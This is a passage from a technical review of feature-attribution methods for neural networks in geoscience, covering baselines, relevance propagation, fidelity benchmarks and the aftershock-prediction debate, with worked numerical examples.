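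Input times gradient can also understate an input's importance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. The same can happen in a flood network once its predicted probability is close to 100%. Slightly less rain would barely change the prediction, so the heatmap may be almost blank for the most dangerous storms.

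### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve both problems by averaging the gradient over a path. The path starts at a baseline, which is a reference input b, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. If the baseline is calm air, the gradient rises evenly from 0 to 6 and averages 3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 between baseline and input gives 9, the true change in output. If the baseline is the usual wind speed of 2, the gradient averages 5 as it rises from 4 to 6, and the distance is 1. The result is 5, which matches the change in output from 4 to 9. The baseline therefore determines whether the attribution accounts for the whole force on the roof (9) or only the force above the usual level (5).

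In practice, a computer adds up gradients at evenly spaced points along the line. For the wind and a baseline of 0, 20 steps give 9.45 and 300 steps give 9.03. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

The inputs' scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness, but when there are several inputs, this total can be divided in more than one way. Suppose the size of a debris flow equals the smaller of two supplies, water and loose sediment, and a slope has 1 unit of water and 3 of sediment. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give water a score of 1 and sediment 0, because water is the scarcer supply at every point along the line. Shapley values give each of them ½, because neither can cause a flow without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use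 the same function as an abstract example, admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. These proofs help only users who want those axioms to hold.

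The straight line can also pass through weather that never happens. The midpoint between a map with a storm over Florida and one with a storm over Texas is a map with two half-strength storms. Higgs and colleagues warn that the gradients at such points can distort the result.

### Four baselines for one temperature map

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) tested how much the baseline matters in a climate problem, using 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The network received a map of one year's average temperatures in one simulation, with 10,512 grid points, and predicted that year's global temperature averaged over all the simulations. Averaging over the simulations removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño and leaves the changes caused by greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences. The network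 had two hidden layers, of eight and five units. It trained on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was about 0.07°C.

For the 2022 map from one simulation, the network predicted 15.4°C. The researchers explained this single prediction against four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
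| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the Earth is warmer than 0°C. The reverse is true of large parts of the deep tropics. A reader who saw the map for only one of these questions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which regions the network relies on.

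Mamalakis and colleagues take the first map as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above freezing. But the high tropical scores may also reflect the choice of zero as the baseline. In a linear model, each input contributes w(x − b), its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a tropical grid point at 27°C scores high partly because 27 is far from 0. The network was also never trained on a map of zeros. The 2025 result is easier to interpret. That year's map had a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific, and the scores there were low, as expected if the network ignores natural fluctuations.

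The researchers made every map twice, once with integrated gradients and once with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by working backward through small parts of the network. With the same baseline, the two maps were almost identical, so the baseline mattered far more than the method. The researchers note, however, that their network was simple and the task close to linear, which probably helped the methods agree. A fair comparison of two methods requires the same baseline for both, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. According to Mamalakis and colleagues, geoscience papers in 2022 typically didn't discuss the baseline.

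### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't ask the user for a baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the prediction itself and divides it among the units in the layer below, according to how much each one contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule is

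R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) × R_k

R_k is the relevance of unit k in the upper layer. The contribution z_jk is the output of unit j in the lower layer times the weight connecting it to k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the units that feed into k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for any that goes to the biases, the constants that units add to their sums.

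Suppose a unit in a flood network receives +6 from heavy rain and −2 from dry soil, and has a relevance of 4. The basic rule gives rain 4 × 6/4 = 6 and soil 4 × (−2)/4 = −2. If the two contributions had nearly cancelled, the rule would have divided by almost zero and produced enormous scores. Other rules avoid this or put more emphasis on positive evidence:

| Rule | Change to the basic rule | Rain | Dry soil | Total |
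|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | Adds ε to the denominator | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | Multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | Ignores negative contributions | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In practice ε is much smaller, so less relevance disappears. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule would hide that dry soil is reducing the flood. It can still be a sensible choice, as with the network Higgs and colleagues describe, which turns satellite and lightning data into radar images. Its output can't be negative, and the researchers cared most about intense storms.

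LRP scores also depend on how the network is built. If a single unit squares a wind speed of x = 3, the wind receives all the relevance, a score of 9. But most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero and can only approximate a curve with short straight lines. Near x = 3 the line is 6x − 9, so the basic rule gives the wind 18 and the biases −9. Ancona and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks, the epsilon rule is equivalent to input times gradient and therefore has a hidden baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks whose outputs are identical for every input.

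LRP runs the network only on the actual input, so it needs no artificial weather maps. It is also fast and works for time series. Higgs and colleagues report a study of a recurrent network that predicts fine-particle air pollution, in which a small subset of the variables and time steps received about 80% of the relevance. A network retrained on only this subset predicted about as well as the original.

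### Covering part of the map

Occlusion requires no knowledge of the network's layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how the output changed. The score of a patch P is

R(P) = f(x) − f(x with P replaced)

This method needs a baseline too, because the score depends on what replaces the input. In the wind example, replacing the speed of 3 with calm air gives a score of 9, while replacing it with the usual speed gives 5. The scores also may not add up to the total. In the debris-flow example, removing either the water or the sediment stops the flow, so each scores 1. Together they add up to 2, although the whole flow is only 1.

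The result also depends on the patch size. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, only the larger squares picked out the main subject of a photograph. Occlusion can take hours for one image. Covering the temperature map of Mamalakis and colleagues one point at a time would take 10,512 extra runs of the network, whereas a gradient map takes one backward pass. Setting a patch of a rainfall map to zero can also put a perfectly dry square in the middle of a storm, which is as impossible as the storms that shuffling creates.

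Class-activation maps are a cheaper way to find the important region of an image. They use the maps A_k that the filters in the last convolutional layer produce. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), first averages the gradient of the output y over all Z points of each map, and then uses these averages as weights to combine the maps:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k

L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

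The original method, CAM, took the weights directly from the network, but worked only for networks with a particular kind of final layer. In an example photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted much the same areas as occlusion with a tiny fraction of the computation. Its maps are coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in two widely used image networks. If such a map covered a region 700 km wide, each cell would be 50 km across, which may be enough to show which storm mattered but not which part of it.

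### The smallest change that alters the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends looking for the smallest such change. For a debris flow, the explanation might be that the model would not have predicted one if the rain had peaked at 18 mm per hour instead of 24. An emergency manager can understand this without knowing what a gradient is. One prediction may have several counterfactuals, such as less rain or less burned ground, and a feature that stays the same in one of them may still have influenced the prediction.

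The method is harder to use on maps, which have thousands of inputs. The smallest change that alters the prediction is often a pattern spread over the whole image, too faint to see. Computer scientists call this an adversarial perturbation and use it to fool image classifiers. The 2017 paper therefore stresses that the altered input must be possible as well as close to the original.

Climate scientists use "counterfactual" for a different comparison. Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which scientists chose other levels of global warming and used networks to estimate how an observed extreme event would have turned out with the same weather pattern. A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction, because the analyst starts with a chosen result and searches for a change in the inputs that would produce it.

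### Why regression is harder to explain

Computer scientists developed most of these methods for classification, where a network chooses between categories. Most geoscience problems are regression problems, where the network predicts a quantity such as a temperature or a river level. The formulas still apply to regression, but their results are harder to interpret.

A classifier's prediction has a natural comparison, such as tornado versus no tornado, but a forecast of 35°C has no opposite. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should specify a reference value when asking for an explanation. In their example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the higher bid sets the price. The bidders share the credit about equally when the price is compared with 0, but only the first bidder matters when it is compared with the seller's minimum of 1,000.

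To explain a prediction relative to a reference value with LRP, Letzgus and colleagues either retrain the network on outputs near that value or rewrite its last layers so that small differences show up. Subtracting the reference value from the output isn't enough, because that only changes a bias in the last layer and leaves the inputs' scores essentially the same.

The sign of each score also matters more in regression. Suppose warm water raises a hurricane's predicted wind speed by 10 m/s, and the change of wind with height lowers it by 8 m/s. A map of absolute values shows two areas of similar importance, and Grad-CAM or the alpha-1-beta-0 rule may show only the warm water. A method that keeps the signs and satisfies completeness shows that the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net increase of 2 m/s. Its scores are in the same units as the forecast, so a meteorologist can judge whether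 their sizes are reasonable.

The climatological average is the obvious baseline for a weather forecast, but it may describe a state that never occurs. The average of 40 years of January maps is smooth and has no storms, unlike the real atmosphere, so the network's output for it may mean little. Researchers often use this baseline without noticing, because they usually rescale each input so that its average is zero. Input times gradient has an implicit baseline of zero, which after rescaling represents the average state.

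Higgs and colleagues suggest other baselines for other purposes, including the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). If an emergency manager asks why tonight's flood forecast is worse than this morning's, the natural baseline is the inputs to this morning's forecast.

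## Do these explanations describe what the network actually does?

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and a plausible explanation can have very low fidelity. For example, a heatmap that highlights warm water beneath a hurricane will look right to any meteorologist, because hurricanes draw their energy from warm water, even if the network relied on something else. Experts also differ in what they expect to see, and a researcher with a dozen methods to choose from can easily publish the map that matches their expectations.

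One common check is to delete the features an explanation highlights and measure how much the prediction worsens. This can show that one method finds more important features than another, but the better method may still miss the features that matter most. A stricter test is to invent a function in which each input's contribution is known, train a network to reproduce it, and compare the heatmap with those known contributions.

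### Sea temperatures with a known answer

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the usual temperature for the time of year. Each map has 458 grid points, and its random values have the same correlations between places as real monthly observations. Every grid point has its own function C_i, made of six straight segments, and the output is the sum:

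y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + … + C_458(x_458)

An anomaly of zero always contributes zero, so with average temperatures as the baseline, the true contribution of grid point i is C_i(x_i), however complicated the whole function is.

A network with six hidden layers was trained on 900,000 of these maps. On the other 100,000, it explained just over 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. The researchers then correlated each heatmap with the true contributions, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation was close to zero for gradients alone, but about 0.8 for input times gradient, integrated gradients, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and occluding one grid point at a time.

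Gradients did so badly because they measure how sensitive the output is to each input, rather than how much that input contributed. If the output rises by 2 for each degree of warming at some grid point, and the water there is half a degree cooler than usual, the gradient is +2 but the contribution is −1. Anomalies are negative about as often as positive, so the sign of the gradient barely predicts the sign of the contribution. In one test map, the gradients were negative over the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contributions were positive.

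The best methods scored 0.8 rather than 1, and the network may account for part of the shortfall. Input times gradient describes a linear model exactly, yet its maps for the linear regression had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth, because the regression had learned the wrong function. This kind of test measures how faithful an explanation is to the network only if the network closely matches the invented function. That function is also a sum in which no grid point changes the effect of another, so the test can't measure how well the methods handle combinations such as heavy rain on ground that is already wet.

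The alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP also failed, because it gave every grid point a score with the same sign as the prediction. At each layer, the rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below in positive fractions, so the sign of the prediction passes unchanged to the inputs. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a place pushed the prediction up. In one example, the rule marked the whole Atlantic as a positive contributor, although the Atlantic had lowered the output.

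For example, suppose that in a small network the Atlantic raises the output by 1 through one hidden unit and lowers it by 3 through another, while the Pacific raises it by 5. The output is 3, and the Atlantic's true contribution is −2. The rule ignores the path that lowers the output and divides the 3 in proportion to the remaining contributions of 1 and 5, giving the Atlantic +0.5 and the Pacific +2.5. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the rule did not confuse the signs in a linear model, which has no hidden units to create such opposing paths.

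### Circles, squares and atmospheric rivers

Many hazard models are convolutional networks, which detect shapes. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated 500,000 images of circular and square frames on a blank background to test explanations of these networks. The network classified each image by which shape covered more pixels, and it was right more than 99% of the time. If an image has 270 pixels in squares and 180 in circles, the pixels in squares should count towards the answer "squares" and those in circles should count against it.

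| Method | Match with truth, sea temperatures | Match with truth, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |

The figures for circles and squares come from a few example images, but the ranking was similar across many more. Three methods that had scored 0.8 on sea temperatures did clearly worse here. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this partly to gradient shattering. As networks get deeper, the gradient varies more erratically from one pixel to the next, until the map looks like noise. The composite rule did best. It applies the basic rule in the network's final layers, which preserves the signs, and the alpha-1-beta-0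 rule in the convolutional layers, which keeps the map smooth.

The known answer is a little less certain in this test than in the first. A pixel belongs to a square only because of the pixels around it, so dividing the credit equally among them is a choice. That choice might explain some of the gap between 0.6 and 1, but not a map that gives circles and squares the same sign.

The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer of the network so that its predictions stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and most of the LRP rules gave the inside of each frame a score of zero, although the network's predictions still depended on the frames. These methods multiply by the input, so an input of zero always scores zero. If a temperature map were switched from kelvin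 to Celsius, a grid point at exactly 0°C would also score zero, even in a model that predicts whether rain will turn to snow. Deep SHAP gave similar results before and after the shift, because it takes its reference values from the training data.

For a more realistic test, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a deeper network to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour that can bring heavy rain. Its inputs were maps of wind and water vapour from climate simulations, and experts had marked the rivers on 456 simulated days. The network chose between none, one, and two or more rivers, and was right 62% of the time. In the example they studied, which had two rivers, the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule all produced explanations too noisy to interpret. The composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted winds associated with the rivers.

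These results don't show that the last two methods were right, because nobody knows the true contributions here and the network may have used patterns outside the areas that the experts marked. The composite rule's score on circles and squares is a better reason to trust its map than the fact that the map shows rivers where a meteorologist would look for them.

### Explanations checked against equations

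In the atmosphere, the effect of one variable usually depends on others. Higgs and colleagues therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, in which the variables multiply each other:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The researchers' small network takes x, y and z and forecasts their values a quarter of a time unit later. When variables are multiplied together, there is no single correct way to divide a forecast among them, so the researchers built a separate reference for each family of methods. They calculated the exact derivatives of the forecast from the equations, without using the network, and put them into each family's formula.

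| Family | Methods | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | The derivative |
| Contribution with a built-in baseline | Input times gradient, three LRP rules | The derivative times the current state |
| Contribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, exact Shapley values | The derivative averaged along a path from the baseline, times the distance |

Across 500 states of the system, each family's scores were closest to that family's own reference. Excluding the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, score sizes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signs agreed with the matching reference in 90–100% of cases and with a mismatched one in 65–76%. Gradients had almost no correlation with the built-in-baseline methods (−0.08 to 0.02), much as in the sea-temperature test. Among those methods, input times gradient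 had a correlation of 0.95 with two of the LRP rules and 0.68 with alpha-1-beta-0.

The Lorenz system circles one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and sometimes crosses to the other. The explanations matched the equations better in the crossing region than on the lobes, even though the network's forecasts were less accurate there. On the lobes, small errors grow slowly and the network forecasts well, but in the crossing region a tiny change can send the system to the other lobe. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch was smaller where the system stretches small changes much more in one direction than in others, as it does when crossing (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast errors tended to be larger in those places, although that relationship was weak (0.23).

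Higgs and colleagues suggest that a network can forecast well on the lobes even if its derivatives there are wrong. Errors hardly grow on the lobes, so many different sets of derivatives give a good forecast, and training does little to favor the right one. In the crossing region, a network can forecast even moderately well only if it has learned the correct dynamics.

The references describe the equations rather than the network, so a mismatch with them doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is wrong about the network. Backpropagation computes a network's gradient exactly, so a gradient that differs from the derivative of the equations correctly shows that the network has learned something different from the physics. For the other methods, a mismatch could come from the network, the method or both. The experiment does show that an accurate forecast is poor evidence that the network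 has learned the right dynamics, at least in a system with three variables.

### Grid points that move together

Correlated inputs cause both kinds of fault. *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models*, a conference poster by Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2024), gives a toy example in which the value at a second grid point is always twice the value at the first. Suppose the values are 2 and 4. One network multiplies the first by 0.25 and ignores the second, another multiplies the second by 0.125 and ignores the first, and a third uses both. All three get 0.5 and make identical predictions for every possible map. A correct explanation gives the two points scores of 0.5 and 0 for the first network, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. If the analyst treats the pair as one feature, its score is 0.5 for all three networks.

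*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this formally, with a computer-checked proof. When features are collinear, so that equally good models can rely on different ones, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the toy example, a ranking that is faithful to each network must change from one network to the next, while a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of them or be incomplete because it declares the two points tied.

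How much correlated inputs affect explanations depends largely on the amount of training data. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, created nine versions of the sea-temperature benchmark with increasingly strong correlations. For each version, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights on each of four training set sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps), for a total of 360 networks. Stronger correlations did not reduce the average match between explanations and the truth. But with 1,000 maps they greatly widened the spread, so that some explanations were close to the truth and others were far off. With a million maps, nearly all the explanations were close, but most hazard data sets are nearer in size to 1,000.

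The researchers then tested whether the methods or the networks were the source of the problem. They computed SHAP values for blocks of neighbouring grid points both by treating each block as a single feature and by adding up the scores of its points. If correlation within the blocks had distorted the separate scores, the two results should have differed, but they were nearly identical. They also found no clear loss of fidelity in other tests. Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions, and that the explanations described them fairly well. The differences were mostly between close neighbours, and grouping the points into blocks of just two by two brought the explanations substantially closer to the truth.

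When the ten networks' explanations agreed with each other, they usually also agreed with the truth. A scientist who doesn't know the truth can therefore train the same network several times, compare the maps, and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement isn't proof, because networks trained on the same flawed records can all learn the same flaw.

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examines FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog from a three-dimensional block of weather data. Explanations of FogNet depended heavily on how the analyst grouped the grid cells, and according to Krell and colleagues, different groupings could lead to opposite descriptions of the model. A small patch may matter little by itself even though the network relies on a large pattern that includes it. A single grouping can therefore mislead, but comparing several can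 show how large the patterns are.

LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of a record, did worst with correlated inputs. Krell and colleagues left it out of their analysis after finding that its explanations had practically no agreement with the truth. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), its performance fell by as much as 90% when the correlation between features reached 0.99.

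Correlation between inputs can also make it unclear which ones an explanation should highlight. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tested explanations of networks that recognise simple shapes in noisy images. Most methods did worse after the researchers smoothed the noise, which made neighbouring pixels similar. If one pixel contains part of the shape plus some noise, and a background pixel contains only the same noise, a good network subtracts the second from the first to remove the noise. The benchmark treats a high importance score for the background pixel as a false positive because that pixel contains no trace of the shape, even though the network uses it.

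### Checks that need no known answer

For real storms, nobody knows how much each input truly contributed to a prediction, so researchers have also devised checks that work on any network. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new heatmaps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot have been describing what it learned. In a second check, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to learn. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces sharper pictures, failed. Its maps still traced the outlines of objects when much of the network was random, much like a simple edge detector.

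Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, used randomisation as one of five criteria for choosing a method in climate science. The others are robustness (a slight change to the input should not greatly change the explanation map), faithfulness (changing high-scoring inputs should affect the prediction most), complexity (a map with a few strong features is easier to read), and localisation (high scores should fall in a region chosen beforehand). They trained two networks to identify the decade from a map of annual temperatures, and scored each explanation method by how much better it did than a map of random values.

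No method did well on every criterion. Integrated gradients, LRP and input times gradient were robust, faithful and fairly simple, but did poorly on randomisation. Gradients and their smoothed variants were equally robust and did well on randomisation, but were less faithful and more complex. The contribution methods probably scored poorly on randomisation because most of them multiply by the input, so a strong warm patch can stand out on the map whatever the network's weights are. Some robustness, complexity and localisation results also changed with the type of network, so Bommer and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the evaluation for their own task.

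The criteria also have weaknesses. Higgs and colleagues point out that near a tipping point, a small change in the weather can have a large effect, so an explanation that changes abruptly may be correct. Faithfulness tests usually alter inputs one by one or at random, which creates physically impossible weather. Localisation has a more basic problem, because someone has to decide beforehand where the high scores should be, and this brings back the expert's expectations that the tests were meant to avoid.

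### What a contribution cannot tell us

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a positive score for rainfall can be worthless as evidence that more rain would raise the predicted risk, although people often read it that way. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is no rain, and the current rainfall is 20 mm per hour. In model A, the risk climbs steadily from 0.1 with no rain to 0.6 at 20 mm, and keeps climbing. In model B, the risk also starts at 0.1, but it peaks at 0.7 at 15 mm, then falls to 0.6 at 20 mm and keeps falling. Rainfall scores 0.5 in both models, but slightly more rain would raise the risk in A and lower it in B.

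The theorem applies to methods with two properties. One is completeness: the scores account for the whole difference from the average prediction over the baseline. The other is linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. A user looks only at the scores and tries to decide which of two ways the model behaves when one feature changes within some range around its present value. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside this range, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to take many shapes there, as neural networks are. Under these conditions,

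p + q ≤ 1

where p is the user's lowest chance of being right among all models that behave the first way, and q is the same for the second way. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than a coin.

The proof generalises the rainfall example. For any behaviour near tonight's value and any score, some model has both, because its output between the baseline and tonight's value can vary in whatever way produces that score. This is a worst-case result, and it does not cover linear models, for which the methods work. Trained networks might avoid the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard data sets and used the scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on that feature locally. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients,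 smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

This is consistent with the scores of 0.8 in the sea-temperature test, because a method can recover how much each grid point contributed relative to average conditions without showing what a further change would do. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small enough change. For a larger one, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. If an emergency manager asks whether the warning would still stand with 5 mm less rain, a forecaster can rerun the model with that amount, adjusting the other inputs so that the storm remains possible.

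### Which disagreements are errors?

Higgs and colleagues use the Lorenz experiment to defend these methods, arguing that two heatmaps of the same prediction can disagree because they measure different things. This is often right. A gradient map and a contribution map should differ, and so should two contribution maps with different baselines. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide combined effects differently.

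But this reply doesn't cover the error in the sea-temperature test. That test had no combined effects to divide and a fixed baseline, so the Atlantic's contribution had only one correct sign, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule got it wrong. The reply also doesn't cover a method that gives different answers when an analyst runs it twice on the same prediction. Krell and colleagues found that SHAP, which estimates its scores from random samples, was unstable with 1,000 or 5,000 runs of the network per map and became stable at 10,000. A study that used too few runs would report noise as a finding.

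Changing units from kelvin to Celsius is a borderline case. It moves a hidden baseline, so the two maps technically measure different things, but a user who never chose a baseline has no way of knowing that.

Maps from retrained networks can disagree even if each one describes its own network correctly. That is enough for an engineer checking one particular model. But if ten equally accurate networks point to ten different parts of the ocean, a scientist can't learn from the maps which parts drive rainfall.

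## Can explanations show whether a model has learned real environmental processes?

A faithful explanation shows what a model relies on, which may not be the process that causes the hazard. A flood model can be accurate because it has learned how soil stores water, or because it has learned something that merely rises and falls with soil moisture. Researchers have found both kinds of case, and the explanations can look equally convincing.

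### One neuron against 13,451 parameters

Large earthquakes trigger aftershocks by changing the stress in the rock around them. Seismologists often predict where aftershocks will occur from the Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping. *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) tested a deep neural network instead. The researchers divided the rock around 118 earthquakes into cubes 5 km across and calculated how the stress had changed in each. Stress has six independent components, and the network received 12 inputs: the size of the change in each component and the negative of that size. It estimated the probability that a cube contained at least one aftershock in the following year. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 adjustable parameters.

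The network had an AUC of 0.849 on earthquakes left out of its training, against 0.583 for the Coulomb criterion. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen cube without any, so guessing would give 0.5. Both had low precision. Aftershocks occurred in only 6% of the cubes the network flagged and 3% of those the Coulomb criterion flagged.

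DeVries and colleagues tested what the network had learned by applying it to an idealised fault 60 km long and comparing the resulting map with 40 simple quantities. Three of these quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components, each explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's map. The researchers concluded that these quantities may control how earthquakes trigger aftershocks. *Deep learning for aftershock location patterns and the earthquake cycle*, a conference abstract by DeVries, Thompson and colleagues (2018), presented the result as evidence against the common view that deep learning produces only black boxes.

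*One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) then used only one of the three quantities in a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit of a network. The regression multiplies the logarithm of its input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability. With these two adjustable numbers, it achieved an AUC of 0.85. The original paper had similarly reported 0.847 for the maximum change in shear stress alone. Mignan and Broccardo also noted that members of that paper's team had obtained about 0.85 from these quantities in 2017, before they built the network.

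They then dropped stress altogether and used two measured quantities:

log-odds = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(r) + 1.16 log₁₀(d)

Here r is the distance from the cube to the fault rupture and d is the average slip on the fault, both in metres. The formula gives a probability of 50% at 24 km from the rupture after 1 m of slip, and at 77 km after 10 m. The true chances are much lower, since only 5.4% of the cubes to which the formula gave a probability above 50% had aftershocks. The formula's AUC was 0.86, slightly better than the deep network's.

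DeVries and colleagues described their network accurately, because its map does look like a map of shear stress, but their inference from the network to the Earth was weak. Shear stress falls with distance from the fault, so a network that had learned "near the fault" would produce almost the same map as one that had learned "heavily sheared rock". A 98% match doesn't show which of the two the network learned, and seismologists had known for decades that aftershocks become rarer with distance.

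The Coulomb criterion may also be better than it looked. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests that it would score about 0.85 if the stress calculation assumed the earthquake had released all the regional stress, though Mignan is a party to the dispute and calls this speculation. Brendan Meade, the original paper's senior author, published a reply in *Nature*. When the paper appeared, DeVries told AFP (*OK computer*, 2018) that many other factors affect where aftershocks occur, and called the work a beginning.

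### Maps made from paintings

Some models score well even though their inputs, unlike those of the aftershock network, have nothing to do with what they predict. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, laid paintings over a map of Europe and used their colours to predict where species live. Most of these models scored well on the usual measures, and some scored better than models based on climate and terrain. Wadoux and colleagues (2020), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, similarly predicted soil carbon content accurately from portraits.

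This works because neighbouring places tend to have similar soils and species, and neighbouring points in a picture tend to have similar colours. Several pictures together act almost like map coordinates. For example, the combination of dark blue in the first, pale yellow in the second and brown in the third might occur only in southern Portugal. If some sites in southern Portugal are in the training data and others are in the test data, a flexible model can use the colours to match the test sites to the training sites and predict similar values.

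Permutation importance or SHAP would rank the paintings for such a model, and the ranking could be faithful to the model, but nobody would take it as an ecological explanation. A rainfall map can serve as a set of coordinates just as well as a painting can, yet if rainfall ranked highest, many ecologists would accept it as the reason the species lives there. Testing a model in regions far from its training data exposes much of this problem.

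Another check is to repeat the analysis with meaningless maps, such as paintings, that are about as smooth as the real ones. If the paintings score 0.80 and the climate variables 0.82, then most of the 0.82 is not evidence that the model has learned anything about climate. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict well without adding to knowledge about soil. In their view, an important feature can suggest a hypothesis, which soil scientists then have to test by experiment.

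### Snow inside a river model

River-flow models provide better evidence that a network can learn a real process. Kratzert and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, found that some values in an LSTM's cell state, its running memory of past weather, rose and fell with the snow in the catchment, although the network had never been given snow measurements. Lees and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, found information about both snow and soil moisture in the cell states of a network trained on British rivers.

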